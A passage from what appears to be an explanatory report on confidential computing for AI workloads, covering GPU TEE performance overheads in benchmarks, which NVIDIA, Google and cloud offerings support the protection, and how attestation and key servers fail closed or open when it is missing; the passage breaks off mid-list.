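The bounce buffer exists because the GPU is outside the processor's TEE. A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), lets a confidential virtual machine verify a device and then admit it to its TEE. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU could then read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, and hardware at both ends of the PCIe link would encrypt the traffic. The processor would no longer spend time encrypting in software or copying data in and out of shared memory.

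The processor and the GPU both have to support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them has to support the link encryption. The B100 and B200 have the necessary hardware, but NVIDIA's white paper of August 2025 still describes the arrangement as something for the future. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system of Intel processors and B200s. Even with TDISP, encrypting NVLink traffic would add the same overhead, because that traffic never passes through the bounce buffer.

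### Features that stop working

Confidential computing mode disables some functions that AI software normally uses. NVIDIA's release notes list several that depend on open access to memory. Programs cannot register areas of main memory for the GPU to use directly, and network cards cannot use GPUDirect RDMA to exchange data directly with GPU memory. If a model runs across several servers, data must therefore go from one GPU to its processor, across the network to the second server's processor, and then to the second GPU. Some services divide the work this way, using one group of GPUs to process prompts and another to generate answers. Asad and Grunseid expect such services to be harder to run confidentially, but they did not measure the overhead.

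Other features are off because they could leak information. Performance counters, for example, show how busy each part of the GPU is, which can reveal what it is computing. A development mode turns them back on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation. The usual GPU timers also do not work properly. Serving software often times several versions of a calculation and picks the fastest, so without a reliable timer it may pick a slow one.

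GPUs can also no longer broadcast data to several others at once through the NVLink switches, and as of August 2025 a feature that helps several programs share one GPU did not work. However, Asad and Grunseid found that the mode does not increase power consumption and that it reserves only 700 MB of a B200's 183 GB of memory.

### A paired benchmark on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on one server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice with the same disks, model files and GPUs, once with the GPUs in confidential computing mode and the virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, and once with both protections off. The comparison measures the combined slowdown but does not separate the processors' share from the GPUs'.

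They restarted the server between runs because earlier programs could leave a GPU in a slow state. In one early test without restarts, the mode appeared to reduce performance by 16% on a workload where the true reduction was 2%.

In the paper's tests, the protection reduced the throughput of well-configured inference, measured in tokens (words or parts of words) produced per second, by about 1 to 3%. With standard settings, the reduction was 30 to 40%. Training on eight GPUs took about 10 to 13% longer, but that range leaves out one of the paper's own results. When a model with 41 billion parameters was trained using 8-bit numbers, a common way to save time, each step took 24% longer. The paper recommends 16-bit numbers for confidential training instead.

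The figures for well-configured inference on several GPUs are based on repeated tests of MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model. Two sets of five runs on eight GPUs showed losses of 2.8% and 3.6%, and one set on four GPUs showed a loss of 1.5%. Most of the other results for this model come from single runs, which vary by about two percentage points either way.

### One step of writing an answer

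A language model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the processor may send the GPU hundreds of small pieces of work. In confidential computing mode, each submission goes through the encrypted command channel. Asad and Grunseid measured the time per submission at 3.45 microseconds with the mode off and 15.7 microseconds with it on.

They then wrote a test program that imitates one step of a 36-layer model serving eight requests at once on a single GPU. Each step needs about 181 submissions. The program can send them one by one, or it can record the whole sequence in advance as a "CUDA graph", which the GPU replays after a single submission.

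| How the work reaches the GPU | Mode off | Mode on | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate submissions | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs |
| One recorded graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs |

In confidential computing mode, the step takes 2.4 times as long when it is sent to the GPU piece by piece, but only about 4% longer when it is sent as a single graph. The GPU does the same arithmetic either way, so most of the slowdown comes from sending it the work.

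The 12 microseconds explain only part of the first gap. Over 181 submissions, they add up to about 2,170 microseconds, which leaves about 1,540 unexplained. The paper attributes the entire gap to the submissions and does not break down the remainder. It calls 12 microseconds a floor because the overhead rose to about 31 microseconds per submission when eight GPUs ran together in confidential mode. The gap in the table averages 20.5 microseconds per submission, which is between the two figures. But this test used one GPU, so the eight-GPU measurement can't directly explain the gap.

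The estimate fits a real model better. On vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, Qwen3.5-9B took 2.28 milliseconds longer per step in confidential computing mode. vLLM breaks its graph at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones, so it still makes about 185 submissions per step. At 12 microseconds each, these submissions account for nearly all of the delay. When vLLM served eight requests at a time, throughput fell by a third. The delay per step is fixed, so it matters less when the GPU serves more requests together and each step takes longer.

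### Why standard settings lose so much

Idle GPU time also contributes to the 30 to 40% losses. Serving programs normally keep the GPU busy by copying the latest tokens back to the processor while the next step runs. In confidential computing mode, that copy goes through the bounce buffer, and the GPU sits idle while the program waits for it to finish.

In a test of 64 simultaneous requests on an unmodified version of SGLang, another popular serving program, the throughput of the small model Qwen3-8B fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. The share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%, so it drew less power.

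The remedy is to have a separate thread wait for the copy while the main program continues. On one GPU, this cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched normal mode. In a larger test with a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, the patched software lost less than 1% on prompts of 1,024 tokens with 256-token answers. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. As of June 2026, the change was not standard in the released serving programs, so a provider that turned on confidential computing without adding the patch could expect the larger loss.

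Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential-computing company Phala, studied the same problem on a B300 and reached a different explanation. vLLM lost 13 to 27% of its throughput in most of their tests. In the case they examined most closely, they traced nearly all the lost time to small copies from the processor to the GPU, which took 44 times as long as usual. They ruled out submission overhead because programs that sent their work piece by piece slowed down equally whether the mode was on or off. This finding is hard to reconcile with Asad and Grunseid's figure of 12 microseconds per submission, although the two groups used different GPUs and loads. Both groups agree that the GPU computes at normal speed and that software should cross the boundary less often.

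Yin and Wang also found that turning off a vLLM setting that overlaps copying with computation recovered 57% of the loss. Most of the remaining loss came from working without overlap, which also slows a normal GPU.

The same bottleneck slows model loading. vLLM's default method took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B's 59 GiB of weights into a confidential B300. A loader that opened several encrypted channels in advance took 8.4 seconds. A provider that can load a model this quickly does not have to keep confidential GPUs on standby for customers.

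The performance loss may be greater on faster GPUs. The same software lost about 10% of its performance on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, because computation took less time but copying did not speed up as much.

### The cost of encrypting traffic between GPUs

Better serving software cannot remove the slowdown caused by encrypting NVLink. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the raw bandwidth between GPUs by 11 to 18%. They reported a loss of about 10% for operations in which all the GPUs combine their results, but the speeds they list for one of these operations, 185 GB per second without encryption and 156 with it, show a 16% loss.

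How much of the slowdown a user notices depends on how the model is divided among the GPUs. In tensor parallelism, the GPUs share the arithmetic of each layer and must combine their results before moving on, which creates a lot of traffic between them, especially while the model reads the prompt. With 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its throughput when the answers were 256 tokens long but only 1.1% when they were 2,048 tokens, because a longer answer spreads the slowdown from reading the prompt over more tokens.

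A hospital that summarises long records is closer to the high end of the range of losses, since it sends long prompts and wants short answers. Two further tests used 256-token answers and increased the prompt from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. When the attention layers were divided between GPUs (tensor parallelism), the loss grew from 9.0 to 14.5%. With a different model, Qwen3.5-397B, whose attention layers were not divided, the loss shrank from 11.1 to 1.9%. These tests had some optimisations switched off, so a production system might lose less. Even so, how the provider divides the model could matter more to the hospital than the headline loss of 1 to 3%.

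### How other measurements compare

NVIDIA published its own figures in 2026, for Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server with patched versions of SGLang and a supporting library. Throughput fell by 2.0 to 7.5% with prompts of 1,024 tokens and by 1.0 to 3.6% with prompts of 8,192. NVIDIA summarises this as "up to 98%" of normal performance, which describes the better cases, while the worst was 92.5%.

Older hardware with less tuning did worse. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a Google Cloud machine with one H100 and tested two models with the protection on and off. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, calculated as a share of the slower, confidential throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the measure most of the other studies use, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. The first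 token also took 22 to 28% longer to arrive, on average.

In confidential computing mode, the larger model also stopped gaining throughput sooner, at 32 simultaneous requests rather than about 40 on the ordinary machine. The paper suggests reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity on similar machines. It did not record where the extra time was spent, so its results cannot show how much of the lost performance better software would recover. The test machine had Secure Boot disabled, so it was not a fully secured production system.

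Schambach and colleagues measured the largest slowdown, running the small model Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 with Intel TDX. The overhead was 62.8% for one request at a time and fell to 35.0% for batches of 64.

| Study | GPU | Workload | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference, tuned software | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
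| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training, 16-bit | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Inference, standard vLLM | 13–27% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Inference, patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Inference at a fixed request rate | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Inference, small model | 35.0–62.8% |

The lowest figures in the table come from companies with a commercial interest in them. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which sells confidential AI services. Their paper also reports its unfavourable results and the settings behind each one, which makes it easier to check than a bare percentage. Its low figures credibly describe what careful engineers can achieve, but a hospital choosing a service should still ask for measurements on its own kind of documents, with the software the provider runs.

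### Expensive protection gets switched off

Asad and Grunseid argue that most operators will give up a guarantee that halves throughput. At the 39% loss they measured with standard SGLang, a provider would need about 164 GPUs to do the work of 100, which supports their argument. At a 3% loss, it would need about 103.

NVIDIA has already made such a trade. It left NVLink encryption out of Protected PCIe on Hopper for speed, and restored it only with Blackwell, which has dedicated cipher hardware in the links.

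Providers face the same choice on every machine, because they can turn confidential computing mode on or off by resetting the GPU. If a provider turned it off to handle heavy demand, the hospital would get the same summaries, perhaps a little faster, and would learn of the change only if it checked the GPU's attestation again.

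## Which chips and clouds offer the protection?

A provider can turn on confidential computing mode only if its accelerators support it. The server's CPU must also support confidential virtual machines, unless the customer controls the whole server. The cloud company must also offer this combination in a region the customer can use. Some hardware that looks suitable on a specification sheet fails one of these conditions.

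### Support by accelerator

The table is current as of early December 2026. The NVIDIA entries come mostly from the company's technical pages, including *Supported Platforms*, a list of hardware tested for confidential containers. "One server" means up to eight GPUs.

| Accelerator | Feature present | Largest protected unit | Processor required |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | No | – | – |
| NVIDIA H100, H200 | Yes | One GPU, or one server in Protected PCIe mode | AMD with SEV-SNP or Intel with TDX |
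| NVIDIA B200, B300 | Yes | One server | AMD with SEV-SNP or Intel with TDX |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 | Yes | One GPU | AMD with SEV-SNP or Intel with TDX |
| NVIDIA GB200, GB300 (NVL72 racks) | Yes, in the GPU | One rack, on bare metal only | Grace, built in; no confidential virtual machines |
| NVIDIA HGX Rubin NVL8 | Yes | One server | x86 (Intel or AMD) |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes | One rack | Vera, built in |
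| Google TPU 8t, 8i | No | – | – |
| Google TPU 8tx | Yes, announced November 2026 | Not published | AMD EPYC with SEV |

The A100 predates the feature, which Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, date to NVIDIA's Hopper generation.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, published in July 2026, describes confidential computing across all eight GPUs of a B300 server, and Yin and Wang ran their experiments on one. A draft of NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* includes the B300 server, but the released list does not. A provider that wants to run confidential containers on a B300 may therefore have working hardware but no tested configuration to follow.

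These entries don't show whether AMD's Instinct accelerators, Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend offer the protection. Each maker designs its own root of trust and memory protection, so a buyer of those chips needs a dated support list from the maker. SEV-SNP is a feature of AMD's EPYC processors, and its protection does not extend to an Instinct accelerator in the same server.

### Why an update cannot add the feature

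If NVIDIA gave the A100 a signing key through a driver update, the provider installing the update could copy the key and use it to sign reports from an imitation GPU. A root of trust has to be in the chip before the provider receives the chip, so manufacturers fuse it in at the factory.

The isolation also depends on circuits, such as those that encrypt the processor's memory, and an update cannot add circuits to a finished chip.

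However, an update can enable a feature that the silicon already has. NVIDIA announced general access to the H100's single-GPU mode with CUDA 12.4, and owners did not need new chips. The multi-GPU mode on Blackwell also arrived after the hardware. So a buyer should check both whether a chip has the circuits and whether the maker has released software that uses them.

### The Grace Blackwell case

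The GB200 and GB300 combine Blackwell GPUs with Grace, a processor that NVIDIA designed around Arm cores. A full NVL72 rack holds 72 of the GPUs and 36 Grace processors. The GPUs support confidential computing, but sources conflict on whether Grace can run the confidential virtual machine normally used with them.

In the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user learned that NVIDIA's small desktop computer lacks support for confidential computing and asked whether all Grace Blackwell chips, including the GB200, lack it too. The answer was that the limit is "specific to the GB10", the desktop's chip. The server manufacturer Supermicro goes further on its *Secure AI* page, which presents the B300 server and the GB300 rack together and advertises support for confidential virtual machines without distinguishing between them.

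Grace does not support confidential computing, according to NVIDIA's technical description of its Rubin platform. A table there lists the feature as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for its successor, Vera. The list of hardware tested for confidential containers is consistent with this, since its only processors are from AMD and Intel. The forum answer may have been about the GPU alone. Supermicro's statement makes sense for the B300 server, which works with an Intel or AMD processor, but a confidential virtual machine on a GB300 would need confidential computing support that its Grace processor lacks.

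According to Sina's Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA nevertheless extended its confidential computing to Grace Blackwell racks in October 2026. On the same day, it launched Confidential Bare Metal, a way of using the technology without a virtual machine. This fits with the extension to Grace, because if Grace cannot protect a virtual machine from its host, the remaining option is to give the customer the host.

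### What Confidential Bare Metal leaves to the tenant

Renting "bare metal" means renting a whole physical server, without the cloud company's hypervisor or any other customers on it. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* notes that this reduces the operator's access even without confidential computing. But bare metal does not prove to the tenant what the server is running, or stop the operator from reaching the data in some other way.

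Confidential Bare Metal adds hardware isolation, attestation and access controls. Sina reports that NVIDIA is offering it to frontier model developers who want to run their models on other companies' servers. On its product page, NVIDIA says these developers "operate and verify the environment themselves", which keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary.

NVIDIA's documentation compares this with the two older arrangements. A pod, mentioned in the last row, is a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together.

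| Arrangement | What the tenant controls | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential Bare Metal | The host and all its software | The tenant's own host software and administrators |
| Confidential virtual machine | The virtual machine and the program in it | The hardware boundary around the machine, plus required deployment controls |
| Confidential containers | The program in the pod | The hardware boundary around the pod, plus separate management software and an enforced policy |

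On bare metal, no hardware boundary separates the model from the server's operating system. The tenant has to secure that operating system, the drivers, the serving program and the accounts of everyone who can log in. Someone who steals an administrator's password for the host could read the weights from memory. With a confidential virtual machine, someone with the same password would see only ciphertext, if the hardware works.

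The hospital also gets a weaker promise, because the tenant in this arrangement is the company that developed the model. The arrangement hides the model's weights and the hospital's record from the data centre's owner, but it does not hide the record from the developer's administrators. Sina reports that Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to Model Vault, the product whose serving software it intends to open to auditors. A hospital that buys such a service and reads that "the provider cannot see your data" should ask whether "the provider" means the data centre, the developer or both.

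The exchange may be good for the model owner. A developer with a strong security team may prefer to trust its own administrators over a cloud company's, and bare metal also lets it choose and patch all of its software.

### Vera Rubin and the rack-scale TEE

Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, replaces the Grace processor with Vera, which supports confidential computing. NVIDIA describes the result as the first TEE that covers a whole rack. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack combines 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the links between them into one security domain. According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every bus, including the whole NVLink network.

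The larger domain matters for the biggest models. B300 and Rubin GPUs each have 288 GB of memory, so a protected server of eight B300s has about 2.3 TB, while a protected rack of 72 Rubins has about 20.7 TB. In the rack, a model too large for one server can use NVLink for all traffic between its GPUs and avoid the slow confidential route between servers.

Another reason the processor has to be inside the protected domain is that NVIDIA connects each Vera closely to its GPUs, which lets programs treat the memory of both as a single pool. If the processor could not protect its share, part of a model's working data would lie outside the TEE.

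NVIDIA says this protection reduces speed very little. The outside benchmarks from 2026 tested Hopper and Blackwell, so they cannot confirm that claim for a Vera Rubin rack.

NVIDIA also sells Rubin GPUs in conventional eight-GPU servers with x86 processors, called HGX Rubin NVL8. The October announcement covered these too. They suit a provider that already runs Intel or AMD servers, but their protected domain is limited to a single server, as it was with Blackwell.

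### Google's first confidential TPU

Google designs its own AI accelerators, called TPUs. In November 2026 AMD announced that its EPYC processors would host the TPU 8tx, which it called the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing.

The TPU 8tx uses the same accelerator silicon as the TPU 8t, which Google launched in April 2026, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. The main difference for security is the host processor, which is Google's own Axion for the 8t and an AMD processor with SEV for the 8tx. Google has not explained the choice, but TechRadar guesses that Google's audited confidential computing software runs only on x86 processors. Axion and Nvidia's Grace also use the same Arm core, Neoverse V2, so Google and Nvidia may have met the same limit.

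According to AMD's outline of the mechanism, the system checks each TPU's identity and security settings before letting it read the protected memory directly. Prompts, weights and intermediate results stay encrypted in the processor's memory and on the way to the TPU, and hardware isolation protects them while the TPU computes. The mechanism resembles trusted device I/O, the planned replacement for the bounce buffer on NVIDIA's systems. If it works the same way, that would help explain why Google claims a near-zero loss of performance.

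Buyers can't yet check much of this. TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished and that, as of November, Google's documentation still stated that customers could not attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines. It also cites a report by the hardware site ServeTheHome that ties Google's choice of processor to a 2027 schedule for qualifying the system. The hospital should treat the TPU 8tx as an announced product until Google documents how a customer can verify one.

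### What else has to line up in the server

Even with a capable GPU and processor, the host has to check several settings before a confidential virtual machine starts. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* lists them, including the processor's TEE, secure boot, memory encryption, the GPU's firmware and the IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of memory a device can reach. An administrator has to enable some of these in the BIOS, the settings program that runs before the operating system. *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* (Hailu, 2026) describes the setup process in 21 pages for one manufacturer's servers with Hopper GPUs.

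The software versions have to match as well, and they change quickly. In August 2025 NVIDIA required particular GPU firmware for Blackwell servers, and a specially modified version of the Linux kernel, 6.12, for hosts with Intel processors. NVIDIA's later list for confidential containers specifies the following:

- the Ubuntu 25.10 operating system on the host, with kernel 6.17 or newer
- version 6.18.5 of the kernel inside the virtual machine
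- a patched version of QEMU, the program that creates the virtual machine
- Kubernetes 1.32 or newer

Even if a provider's chips support the protection, its hypervisor and management software may not. Some companies run their containers on Red Hat's OpenShift, whose confidential GPU features were classed by Red Hat as a technology preview when NVIDIA compiled the list. NVIDIA also sets licensing requirements for production use.

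The company warns that support status changes quickly and that its example configuration, a Dell server with two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, is only a snapshot. Any other server needs its own tests.

NVIDIA's design for confidential containers also affects the price, because the provider must put every GPU on a host into confidential mode and assign them all to one confidential virtual machine. The provider cannot reserve one GPU out of eight for the hospital and rent out the other seven without protection. This limit comes from the container design, since Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines side by side on one B300 server. But a provider that follows NVIDIA's design has to dedicate whole servers to confidential work, which may be worthwhile only if enough customers ask for it.

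### Google Cloud, Azure and Amazon

The confidential option is available on particular machine types. On Google Cloud, the machine type's name indicates its chip. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) pairs the A4 with the B200, the A4X with the GB200, the A4X Max with the GB300, the G4 with the RTX PRO 6000 and the A5X with Vera Rubin.

The G4 was the first of these Blackwell machines to make the confidential option generally available. Google offered it in preview in April 2026 and fully released it in October, according to RTTNews' *Google Cloud, NVIDIA To Make Vera Rubin-Powered A5X Instances Generally Available* (2026). Customers can also rent the setup Wang and colleagues tested, a confidential machine with a single H100 and an Intel processor.

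Google uses bare metal for its largest machines, which is consistent with the missing feature in Grace. ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin*, a Russian trade report, lists the A4X Max among the machines that will get rack-scale confidential computing. A hospital that wants to lock Google's administrators out of a virtual machine can use a G4, but a developer that wants a protected GB300 rack has to run the host itself.

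Since September 2024, Microsoft's Azure has sold the NCC H100 v5 series, confidential virtual machines with one H100 and an AMD processor each. Sina also names Azure among the clouds that support NVIDIA's expanded programme, along with CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, three companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware. Customers can't tell from a cloud's support for the programme which machine types have the option, so Azure's own product list is more useful than the announcement.

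Amazon instead relies on its Nitro System, which moves networking, storage and management onto separate cards and leaves a small hypervisor that gives Amazon's staff no way to log in. Because Amazon builds this barrier itself, the system is a poor fit for customers who distrust the company, though it may suit those worried mainly about a rogue employee or another customer.

| Cloud | Machine | Accelerator | Confidential option |
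|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Single-GPU virtual machine | H100 | Available, with Intel TDX |
| Google Cloud | G4 | RTX PRO 6000 | Generally available since October 2026 |
| Google Cloud | A4X Max, bare metal | GB300 | Announced October 2026 |
| Azure | NCC H100 v5 | H100 | Generally available since September 2024, with AMD SEV-SNP |
| Amazon | Machines on the Nitro System | Several | Isolation by Amazon's own cards and hypervisor |
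| CoreWeave | HGX Rubin NVL8, bare metal first | Rubin | Planned as of October 2026 |

In the last row, CoreWeave only "intends" to extend NVIDIA's protection to the servers, which it expected to receive in the last quarter of 2026. The plan is one of six layers in CoreWeave's Zero Trust AI Framework. Some of the other layers involve technical controls, such as encryption keys that the customer holds. Another is a commitment not to train models on customers' data, and customers must rely on CoreWeave to keep it. A customer who reads the six layers as a single guarantee could easily mistake that commitment for a property of the hardware.

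Availability also depends on the region. RTTNews reports that Google plans to expand the A5X in Europe, but a region can offer a machine type without its confidential option. A hospital that must keep its records in the EU needs to ask for both in the same EU region.

Some customers run the hardware on their own premises instead of in the cloud. Google began previewing its Gemini models on customers' own Blackwell servers in April 2026, and NVIDIA lists a similar arrangement between Dell and SpaceXAI. The customer controls the machines in these arrangements, and the confidential mode protects the developer's weights from the customer.

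### How much AI compute could run this way?

The largest possible share of the world's AI compute that could run confidentially is a simple fraction:

largest share = compute on capable accelerators in supported servers ÷ all installed AI compute

NVIDIA was making more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month by December 2026, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*. At 72 GPUs per rack, that could add at least 72,000 capable GPUs a month to the top of the fraction. Google plans to deploy up to 960,000 of them, or about 13 months of production at that rate.

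The share also depends on whether one counts GPUs or computing power. By NVIDIA's figures, a Rubin GPU can do 50 quadrillion low-precision operations per second when running a model, and a Blackwell GPU can do 10 quadrillion. A company might use 50,000 Blackwell GPUs, paired with Grace processors, for ordinary virtual machines and run 10,000 Rubin GPUs in confidential mode. The confidential GPUs would be about 17% of its GPUs (10,000 ÷ 60,000) but would provide 50% of its computing power (500,000 ÷ 1,000,000).

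Calculating what share of the world's AI chips offer the protection would require a count of every A100, TPU, Trainium and Ascend chip still in use, which production figures cannot provide. It would also require sorting Blackwell GPUs by the processor they are paired with, because those paired with Grace qualify only on bare metal. Without those counts, any percentage would be a guess.

The share of chips running in confidential mode must be smaller than the share that could. MarketBeat reports that Amazon and Google were both using Vera Rubin systems in production by December 2026, but that doesn't mean either company had turned the protection on. Google scheduled the A5X for general release in November, when it was still only planning rack-scale confidential computing on its bare-metal machines.

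NVIDIA announced the B200 chip in March 2024, but confidential computing took a long time to reach production on it. In March 2026, the cloud company Corvex (2026) announced that it had verified a production deployment of confidential computing on B200 servers with Intel processors, and said it was among the first companies to do so.

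## What happens to the guarantee when the hardware feature is missing?

If the hospital's next record goes to a server with A100s, which lack confidential computing, or with H100s that have it turned off, the summary still comes back as usual. But according to NVIDIA, system administrators could have read the record and the model's weights.

The hospital could check a protected machine before sending the record, but with an unprotected machine it has to rely on what the provider tells it. The provider may still be honest and careful. How much this matters depends on what the provider promised.

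| Promise | What still helps without a TEE | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The operator cannot read your prompts | Encrypted connections and disks, limits on staff access, contracts, audits | Any barrier against someone who controls the host |
| The host cannot copy the weights | Encrypted storage, a key server that checks identities, licence terms | Any barrier once the weights are decrypted |
| You can check which software is running | Published source code, signed releases, audits | Proof that this machine runs that code |

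### "The operator cannot read your prompts"

Without a TEE, the hospital still has network encryption, disk encryption and virtual machines, but these don't protect it from the provider's administrators or anyone who has taken over one of their accounts.

A provider can reduce the number of staff who could access or alter customers' virtual machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest leaving the provider's management programs out of those machines, which removes one way in for staff. They also suggest limiting access to the control plane, the set of interfaces for shutting down, duplicating or reconfiguring machines. Otherwise, an administrator who cannot log in to a machine might still duplicate it or change its security settings.

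Outsiders can't easily verify such limits. For its Nitro System, Amazon also promises in its service terms that its staff have no access, and a third party has reviewed the design. Both give the hospital some reason for confidence, but a review covers only the system as it was at the time, and a contract helps only if the hospital learns of a breach. The hospital would probably never find out if an administrator copied a few pages of memory.

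### "The host cannot copy the weights"

The model owner can still store the weights encrypted and keep the key on its own server. Without attestation, the server needs another way to decide who gets the key. Confidential AI explains that in ordinary Kubernetes, each pod presents an identity issued by the control plane, and the key server trusts it. A host that runs the control plane can give that identity to its own program.

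Even if the right program gets the key, it has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the host can then read them from memory. Confidential AI gives the example of a company that has spent millions of dollars training a specialised model and licenses it to a customer, who runs it on their own machines. The customer could copy the weights and stop paying. A licence can forbid this, but to enforce it the company would have to discover the copy and prove where it came from.

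An exposed prompt reveals one record, and the hospital can send the next one elsewhere. But a model owner cannot recall copied weights, so a single unprotected machine can expose the whole model. Without a trusted execution environment (TEE), the owner's safest option is to run the model on machines it controls and have customers send their prompts there. This protects the weights, but the hospital then has to trust the model owner with its records.

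### "You can check which software is running"

A provider can publish its source code, sign its releases and invite auditors. The hospital can learn from this what the program would do, but it can't confirm that the machine handling its record is running that program.

Some clouds offer a signed report that looks much like a TEE's attestation. Amazon Web Services' *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* describes one such report. Amazon's hypervisor signs the report, which lists measurements of a virtual machine's start-up. Amazon controls the initial boot code, and the two measurements generally used for it always have constant values so that Amazon can update the code safely. A customer can use the report to detect changes to its own software but still has to trust Amazon's hypervisor and boot code.

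Losing this promise also weakens the first one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that if the data owner cannot check the workload, the data may remain confidential, but the data owner has to trust the model owner as well as the service provider.

### Refusing to run

A system that fails closed does not run on a machine without the protection. Confidential AI's design for model weights works this way. The model owner sends the customer an encrypted volume containing the weights and gives the key to a key server. A pod that runs a different program, or the right program with different arguments, can still receive the volume but gets no key. A machine without a TEE cannot produce the required attestation, so the weights stay encrypted there.

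Withholding the decryption key from a machine without a TEE is safer than having the serving program look for a TEE and exit if it finds none. The host controls an unprotected machine and could remove that check from the program, but it cannot decrypt the weights without the key.

Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs Kubernetes pods inside confidential virtual machines, has a key server that also fails closed by default. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a trial that needs neither a TEE nor a GPU. The client requests a secret with fake evidence, and the server returns "Access denied by policy". According to the guide, this denial is expected and confirms that the policy is working.

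NVIDIA's GPU driver has a weaker safeguard. In full confidential computing mode, it accepts no work until someone sets a "ready" bit, either with the attestation software or by hand. This prevents accidental use of an unchecked GPU, but a careless virtual machine administrator could set the bit without checking the GPU. In development mode the bit is already set, which NVIDIA lists as a known issue. A program that treats any working GPU as verified could then send data to a GPU in development mode, even though that GPU would fail attestation.

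### Running with a warning

Systems can also fail open, meaning they run without the protection, though some warn the user. Intel Trust Authority does something similar when a machine's evidence fails one of the customer's policies. According to Intel, it can still issue a token that lists the policies that did not match, unless the customer has turned on an option called PolicyMustMatch. The machine may still have a genuine TEE, but one running the wrong software. With the option off, the customer's key server has to check the list, because a server that checks only Intel's signature could release the key anyway.

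Intel's default policies do not solve this. They check that the TEE is genuine and its trusted computing base is up to date, but Intel notes that they do not check anything specific to the workload.

A warning can also appear where the user never sees it. In a tutorial by Confidential Containers (2024), the key server logs a warning that it is skipping a check on the attestation token because it has no trusted certificate configured, and then releases the secret. Skipping the check did no harm in this test installation, but a hospital using a real service would probably have no access to the key server's log.

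### Running without a warning

The project also provides a runtime that uses an ordinary virtual machine instead of a confidential one, for developers whose machines have no TEE. Confidential Containers' *Documentation* says that this runtime functions the same way but provides no security guarantees. The pod's configuration file names the runtime, so someone can switch from the protected version to the unprotected one by changing that name. Kubernetes reports the pod as "Running" in both cases.

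A hospital therefore learns little from seeing the right runtime name in the file and has to verify the deployment itself. Edgeless Systems, which makes the confidential container product Contrast, warns that its runtime's name is "no indicator for workload trustworthiness", because a pod can use the runtime without attesting.

Some software uses the unprotected version by default. Faasm's *SGX support* describes three ways to build the platform, which runs small cloud programs: without Intel's SGX enclaves, with simulated enclaves, or with real ones. Simulation is the default, so a developer has to choose the hardware version.

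### Offering graded levels

A system can grade how far it trusts a machine and let the owner of the secret decide what to do. *Attestation Results* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, defines four tiers for a verifier's findings: affirming, warning, contraindicated and none. Phones and PCs also have graded protection.

Confidential Containers' *Policies* shows how a key server can use these tiers. It has four built-in settings.

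| Setting | Who can get the secret |
|---|---|
| Allow all | Any machine, including one with no TEE |
| Default | Any machine whose evidence does not come from the test attester |
| Affirming | Only a machine whose trusted computing base the verifier affirms |
| Deny all | Nobody |

The default setting requires some kind of TEE but guarantees nothing about the TEE's trusted computing base. It would not release the hospital's key to a developer's laptop that used the test attester, but it might release the key to a genuine TEE with outdated firmware or the wrong program. The documentation recommends that owners release secrets only when the verifier affirms the machine.

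Owners can also write rules for each secret, such as releasing one only to AMD machines and another only to Intel machines. A hospital could use such rules to allow appointment letters on more machines than psychiatric records. It would still have to decide in advance what level of protection each document needs, and its software would have to apply that decision to every request.

### Test attesters and simulation modes

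Developers need to test confidential software on ordinary computers, so the toolkits include substitutes for the hardware. The Confidential Containers tutorial shows how little separates a test from a real release of secrets:

1. A pod on a machine without a TEE requests a secret. A test verifier, which always approves the evidence, approves it, but the key server's policy denies the request.
2. The developer replaces the policy with one that accepts evidence of the type "sample".
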